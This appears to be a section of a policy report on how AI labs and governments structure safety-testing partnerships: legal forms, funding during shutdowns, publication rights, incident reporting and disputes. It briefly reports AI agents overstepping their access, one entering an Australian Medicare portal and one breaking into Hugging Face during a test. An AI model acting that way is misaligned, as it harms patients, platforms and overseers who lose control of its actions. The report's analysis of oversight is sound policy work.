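The United States and Russia kept running the International Space Station together partly because neither could do it alone. AI labs and governments can usually manage without each other for a while, so their joint work depends more on what they agree in advance. They have to choose a legal form, then settle who pays, what the work covers, who may publish and what happens when they disagree.

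### What each legal form commits the parties to

The table gives the usual position under American law and practice. The text of a particular agreement can differ.

| Form | What the parties must do | How it ends | Notice due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandum of understanding | Usually nothing that a court would enforce | Either side stops, or the stated term runs out | Whatever the text promises, sometimes none |
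| CRADA | Contribute the staff, equipment and data in the work plan, and follow its rules on inventions and secrets | On its end date, or earlier if one side withdraws | Set in the agreement, commonly 30 days |
| Other transaction | Whatever they negotiate, often payment for each completed stage | On completion, or under a negotiated exit clause | Negotiable |
| Procurement contract | The supplier delivers and the government pays | On completion, or when the government cancels | Written notice, with no fixed minimum if the government simply changes its mind; often 10 days for a supplier to correct a failure |
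| Statute | The agency carries out the duties Congress sets; companies do only what the law requires of them | Congress repeals it, or it reaches an expiry date | None beyond the time a repeal takes to pass |

Binding agreements have not always outlasted non-binding ones. The American testing centre's memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic were not binding, yet both relationships were still in place, on renegotiated terms, in May 2026. The Pentagon had a binding agreement with Anthropic, of a type called an other transaction, but the two sides fell out within months of starting to argue about permitted uses.

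The forms of agreement differ in who can end them. Under a procurement contract, the government can cancel whenever it thinks this is in its interest, but the supplier has no matching right. The government then pays for finished work and reasonable winding-up costs, but not for the profit the supplier expected. Either side can usually leave a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). The law also lets them keep results confidential for up to five years. The company may pay the federal laboratory, but the laboratory cannot pay the company, so a CRADA suits research in which each side brings its own staff.

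Thirty days' notice is short compared with the six months in the American–Russian warhead agreement or the year in the space station treaty. Testers who lose access to a model that quickly may have to abandon an evaluation halfway through. But a lab may release several models in a year and will hesitate to promise access to all of them. Longer notice helps only if the partners use it to finish or hand over work, as CERN's research teams could.

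### Bills to make the testing centre permanent

Only a statute could oblige the Commerce Department to keep a testing centre. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) in the House on 18 June with co-sponsors from both parties. The House science committee approved it unanimously a week later, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

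The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), a revised text of the bill, would create the centre for only five years. The commerce secretary would have to set it up within NIST and appoint a director. Companies could sign voluntary agreements for classified or unclassified tests, and the centre would have no power to make or enforce rules. The text authorises money for six financial years, but if the bill became law in December 2026, the centre's legal authority would expire less than three months into the sixth.

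The sum is $20 million a year, twice the centre's present allocation. An authorisation only permits Congress to provide money, so the centre would still need an appropriation every year. Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the proposal, conceding that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. The committee's chairman, Babin, said in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that the right amount might be higher still. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported that Obernolte had already used the $100 million figure in a broader draft published on 4 June with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

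AP reported that OpenAI has also called for the centre to get more money and support. But OpenAI was asking taxpayers to pay, and a centre that relies on a company's lobbying for its budget has a reason to stay on good terms with that company.

The bill would have prevented only some of the centre's troubles in 2026. It would require the White House to include the director in any interagency process it convenes on AI policy, and would let the director send assessments straight to the National Security Council. NDTV reported that the White House had left the centre off the list of participants in Gold Eagle, its scheme for fixing software vulnerabilities. The bill might also have given the centre's staff a proper hearing before the decisions on Mythos and Fable. But it does not protect the director from dismissal, and under it the director "may" publish evaluations but does not have to. Officials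 could still have removed Collin Burns and told the centre to stop publishing.

The full House had not voted on the bill by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Obernolte hoped to combine it with related bills for a vote in December. On 24 November the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported that House Republicans still wanted to pass the package before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then dies and has to be reintroduced. Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

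The Senate would also have to agree. Two Democrats and two Republicans introduced a similar bill there on 26 February, as MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* reported. An earlier version cleared a Senate committee in 2024 but never became law.

Few people seem to oppose a permanent centre. Even Michael Kratsios, who later helped manage it from the White House, told a House committee early in 2026 that it was important to put the centre into law, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. But he wanted it to concentrate on standards, while Obernolte stressed its evaluations of models.

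The other parts of the package are harder to pass. For three years, the June draft would have overridden state laws on how companies build AI models, and Saxena reports that this provision drew the most opposition. Combining the bills might help the centre get onto a crowded legislative calendar, but could also delay it until there is an agreement on state powers. A dispute about social media held up the law protecting companies that share information about cyber threats in much the same way.

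### Four ways to pay

Annual appropriations let legislators check whether a programme still deserves its money. That is a sensible way to guard against drift, such as the Nunn–Lugar programme's early lack of a long-term plan. But annual funding also means that an unrelated dispute can stop the work.

Multi-year funding protects joint research against funding lapses, but it commits money before anyone knows whether the work will succeed and leaves legislators with less influence over how that money is spent. Britain's four-year plan for UK AISI offers weaker protection because Parliament still approves the spending every year.

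Partners can contribute in kind, with staff, equipment or access, instead of paying money. This helps when payments are politically impossible, as with the seats NASA and Roscosmos exchange on each other's spacecraft. But in-kind contributions are hard to value, and the contributor can withhold them. The most valuable in-kind contribution is a lab's unreleased model, and UK AISI had no substitute for Mythos 5.1.

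A pooled fund has several contributors, so the programme can survive the loss of one. The Moscow science centre and the Alignment Project both worked this way. Each contributor may want a say in the spending, which slows decisions. If a lab pays into a fund run by the body that tests its models, the fund needs a rule that keeps the lab out of decisions about grants and staff.

Advance funding could reduce the working time lost when appropriations lapse. Suppose a programme has 30 researchers, 20 paid from annual government appropriations and 10 by the company. Appropriations then lapse for 29 working days, as in the 2025 shutdown, excluding federal holidays. The 20 public researchers go home, and the programme loses 20 × 29 = 580 person-days. If the agency had funded half of the public posts in advance, with money that did not expire with the annual budget, only 10 people would go home and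 the programme would lose 290 person-days.

The company's researchers can still work during the lapse, but some will have little to do without their partners. Suppose the programme has ten teams, each with one company researcher and two public ones. A company researcher loses half of each day if both public partners are away, and no time if at least one is there. The total loss depends on how the agency divides the ten posts it has funded in advance among the teams.

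| How the agency funds the 20 public posts | Public days lost | Company days lost | Total | Share of the programme's 870 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All from annual money | 580 | 145 | 725 | 83% |
| Half in advance, both posts in five of the teams | 290 | 72.5 | 362.5 | 42% |
| Half in advance, one post in every team | 290 | 0 | 290 | 33% |

Spreading the protected posts across the teams saves another 72.5 days without costing more. A real agency would probably save less, because staff with secure salaries may still need a signature from a furloughed official, as scientists at Los Alamos could have needed in 2025. The agency also has to set aside the ten salaries early, using money it could have spent on something else, and gains nothing in a year without a lapse.

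### What the work covers and who takes part

A broad agreement may produce nothing because nobody has a specific task, as happened with Britain's memorandum with OpenAI. The partners can reduce this risk by naming a first project, the people responsible and a date. But a narrow scope soon goes out of date in AI. The House bill deals with this by asking the centre's director to define which systems it covers and to update the definition. The director would have 180 days to produce the first version with the White House science office, the director of national intelligence and the federal cybersecurity agency, and any of them could delay it.

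An agreement should also apply to whatever office takes over the work. The American centre has had three names in three years. Trump's September order on the term "super intelligence" did not require changes to existing contracts or grants, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, but a future reorganisation might.

Separate agreements for research and procurement can keep a quarrel over sales from ending joint safety work. The separation did little for Anthropic in the first days after Trump's ban, and helped only once a court had blocked the ban. Separate agreements also require two negotiations and two sets of reviews, and the government can no longer offer a large contract in return for better access to a model.

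A lab can protect its research further by working with more than one agency. JASON survived the loss of the Pentagon's contract because the nuclear weapons agency already valued its advice. But involving more agencies gives more people the power to delay a decision and can weaken the ties between scientists, as Hecker thought had happened in the American–Chinese exchanges.

Congress could also give scientists standing permission to work with foreign partners, so they would depend less on officials' approval for each meeting. Saxena reports that Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, plans a bill to let AI labs, universities and think tanks work with Chinese counterparts on safety tests. Congress would have to decide which subjects are safe to discuss, and the critics of the 1990s exchanges would want very few allowed.

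Partners can also divide the work into secret and open tiers, so that one sensitive subject doesn't become a reason to close the whole programme to outsiders. Anthropic's staff, for example, could use the NNSA's list of nuclear warning signs without seeing the secrets behind it. But someone has to decide what belongs in each tier, and an official who is unsure has good reason to choose secrecy. Requiring a yearly review of those decisions would help, though it would take time from people with security clearances, who are already scarce.

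### Publication and incident notice

The American centre stopped publishing most of its assessments because officials told it to, and a right to publish would have made that instruction harder to give. An agreement could require a public summary within, say, 60 days of a test unless a named official explained the delay in writing. The company whose model was tested would have a short period to correct errors and remove trade secrets. This would make a frank report more likely, but a company that expects one might give the testers less time or a weaker version of its model.

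The House bill, by contrast, would exempt information from a company from freedom of information requests, and the centre could not make it public without the company's consent. No federal, state or local government could use it to regulate the company's related activities. These protections might persuade a cautious lab to cooperate, but they could leave officials aware of a danger and unable to publish the details or act on them.

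Testing agreements concentrate on what a model might do, but they also need a rule for reporting incidents that have already happened. OpenAI was late in telling the Australian government that one of the company's agents had accessed a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Such a delay leaves a government less time to close the route the agent used, check whether patients' records were exposed and preserve the evidence. OpenAI and Australia's AI safety institute both support the Alignment Project, but contributing to a research fund does not oblige a company to report an intrusion.

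Several American bills would set deadlines for reporting AI incidents. The Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* describes one that would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous activity. For the gravest incidents, the department would then have 48 hours to notify congressional leaders. A second bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require reports to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

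Both bills direct the reports to American departments. Australia would still have to rely on OpenAI or the US government to pass on a warning, so a lab's agreement with a foreign government should name a contact and set a reporting deadline that runs from when the company first suspects an intrusion. Early reports will sometimes be wrong, so the seven-day bill lets companies file an initial report and add to it later. Officials would still have to sort through false alarms, and a company with a strict deadline might prefer not to look too closely for incidents.

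### Disputes, pauses and restarts

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk within a week of giving it an ultimatum. A dispute clause could have required the technical staff to meet first, then senior officials, then an outside mediator, with neither side imposing penalties for 30 days. Emil Michael thought the two sides were close to agreement even after the designation, so a delay might have been enough for them to reach one. But a government may need to act at once if it believes a supplier has endangered its systems. The clause could let it disconnect a product immediately but make it wait before punishing the company elsewhere.

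Rules for a pause matter most when nobody wants the partnership to end. They should state who can order a pause, how long it may last, and which duties continue, such as reporting flaws and protecting secret data. Work should resume automatically once the reason for the pause is gone, unless someone decides in writing to end it. But a pause is less embarrassing than an ending, so officials may use it to close a programme quietly. The American–Russian research agreement of 2013 stayed in force for more than two years while the governments did nothing under it. A maximum length for any pause would force governments to decide whether to resume the work or end it.

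Agreements also need a rule for late reviews. In November, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced a bill that would require the NSA to review powerful models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, after which the company could release the model even if the review was unfinished. This protects companies from endless delay, but the 2025 shutdown lasted 43 days. If the NSA's reviewers were furloughed during a similar lapse, an unreviewed model could reach the public because Congress had not passed a budget.

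### Testers outside government

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in summer 2026 that an independent, industry-led body oversee frontier AI. NDTV compared it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. FINRA's members fund it, and a federal agency supervises it. An AI body with similar funding could keep testing through a government shutdown and offer higher salaries than the civil service. But the largest labs would presumably provide most of its funding, and without a government supervisor it would have trouble disciplining them.

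The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July, would require independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The government would license competing private verifiers and could revoke the licence of one whose work was unreliable, according to Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes this model. Having several verifiers would protect the system if one closed. Competition might also tempt them to be lenient to win customers, and officials may not find out until something has gone wrong. In late November Trahan was revising the bill to keep stricter state laws in force. Lau and colleagues relayed a Politico report that she might go ahead without Obernolte.

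Company-paid evaluators are already at work, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted them. A lab can hire them without waiting for Congress, but AP noted that the lab can also limit what they see or stop using them. Gottheimer argues that they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government testers. He was promoting his own bill, but he is surely right about clearances, since a private firm cannot grant itself access to nuclear secrets. Senator Mark Warner would put NIST in charge of testing and verifying models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Private firms could still do much of the routine work under his plan.

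### The case against making partnerships hard to end

All of these terms are worth having only if the partnership deserves to survive, and some partnerships may not. Testers who work with the same engineers for years may come to see risks as the company does, or hope to work there. Their need for access to the company's next model, already a worry at UK AISI, adds to the pressure to please it. Economists and political scientists call this capture. A longer agreement gives it more time to develop, but an institute that has to win back its access every few months may be even more anxious to please. Secure access and funding, together with a duty to publish and regular changes of staff, should make testers bolder. The drawback of changing staff often is that new testers need time to learn how a company's systems work.

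A partnership can also make unsafe conduct look responsible. A company may tell customers that government scientists tested its model but omit that the scientists had only a few days, or that the company ignored their advice. Agreements can forbid a company to present testing as approval, but a carefully worded advertisement could still imply approval.

A lasting programme of joint tests would also create more situations in which a company could claim a legal exemption for testing. The AI Kill Switch Act, as written, would apply only to incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Its sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That breach began inside a test, so the bill might not cover similar incidents.

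Another objection is that long agreements are undemocratic, because they let an old government limit what a new one can do, when voters expect the new one to be able to change policy. Obernolte answers that it would be "unhealthy" for every administration to create a new testing agency. That is a good argument for keeping the staff and their equipment, but a weaker one for fixing their mission. His bill would write into law that testing is voluntary and that the centre cannot regulate. The Democrats who take over Congress in January may want compulsory tests, and Trump could veto a bill to change the law. The five-year expiry date limits the problem. A new government should be able to end a partnership, but it should do so openly and give its reasons, so that the public can tell a change of policy from a missed budget deadline.

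Companies also need to be able to leave. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. That June Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019, and it published principles ruling out work on AI for weapons. It dropped that ban in February 2025 and now promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights instead.

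Project Maven continued after Google left and is now the Maven Smart System. Google let its contract run out instead of stopping work at once, which gave the Pentagon months to find other suppliers. Google also remained free to change its mind about military work. An agreement forcing it to continue would have set its managers against its engineers, and an unwilling team is a poor choice for work on weapons or safety.

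A right to leave matters even more in joint testing, where the lab hands over models with their safeguards removed. Few companies would do this if they could never stop. The government can reasonably ask a departing lab to finish the current evaluation, fix the flaws testers have found and keep protecting any secrets it has learned, but the government would need a law to make the lab hand over its next model.
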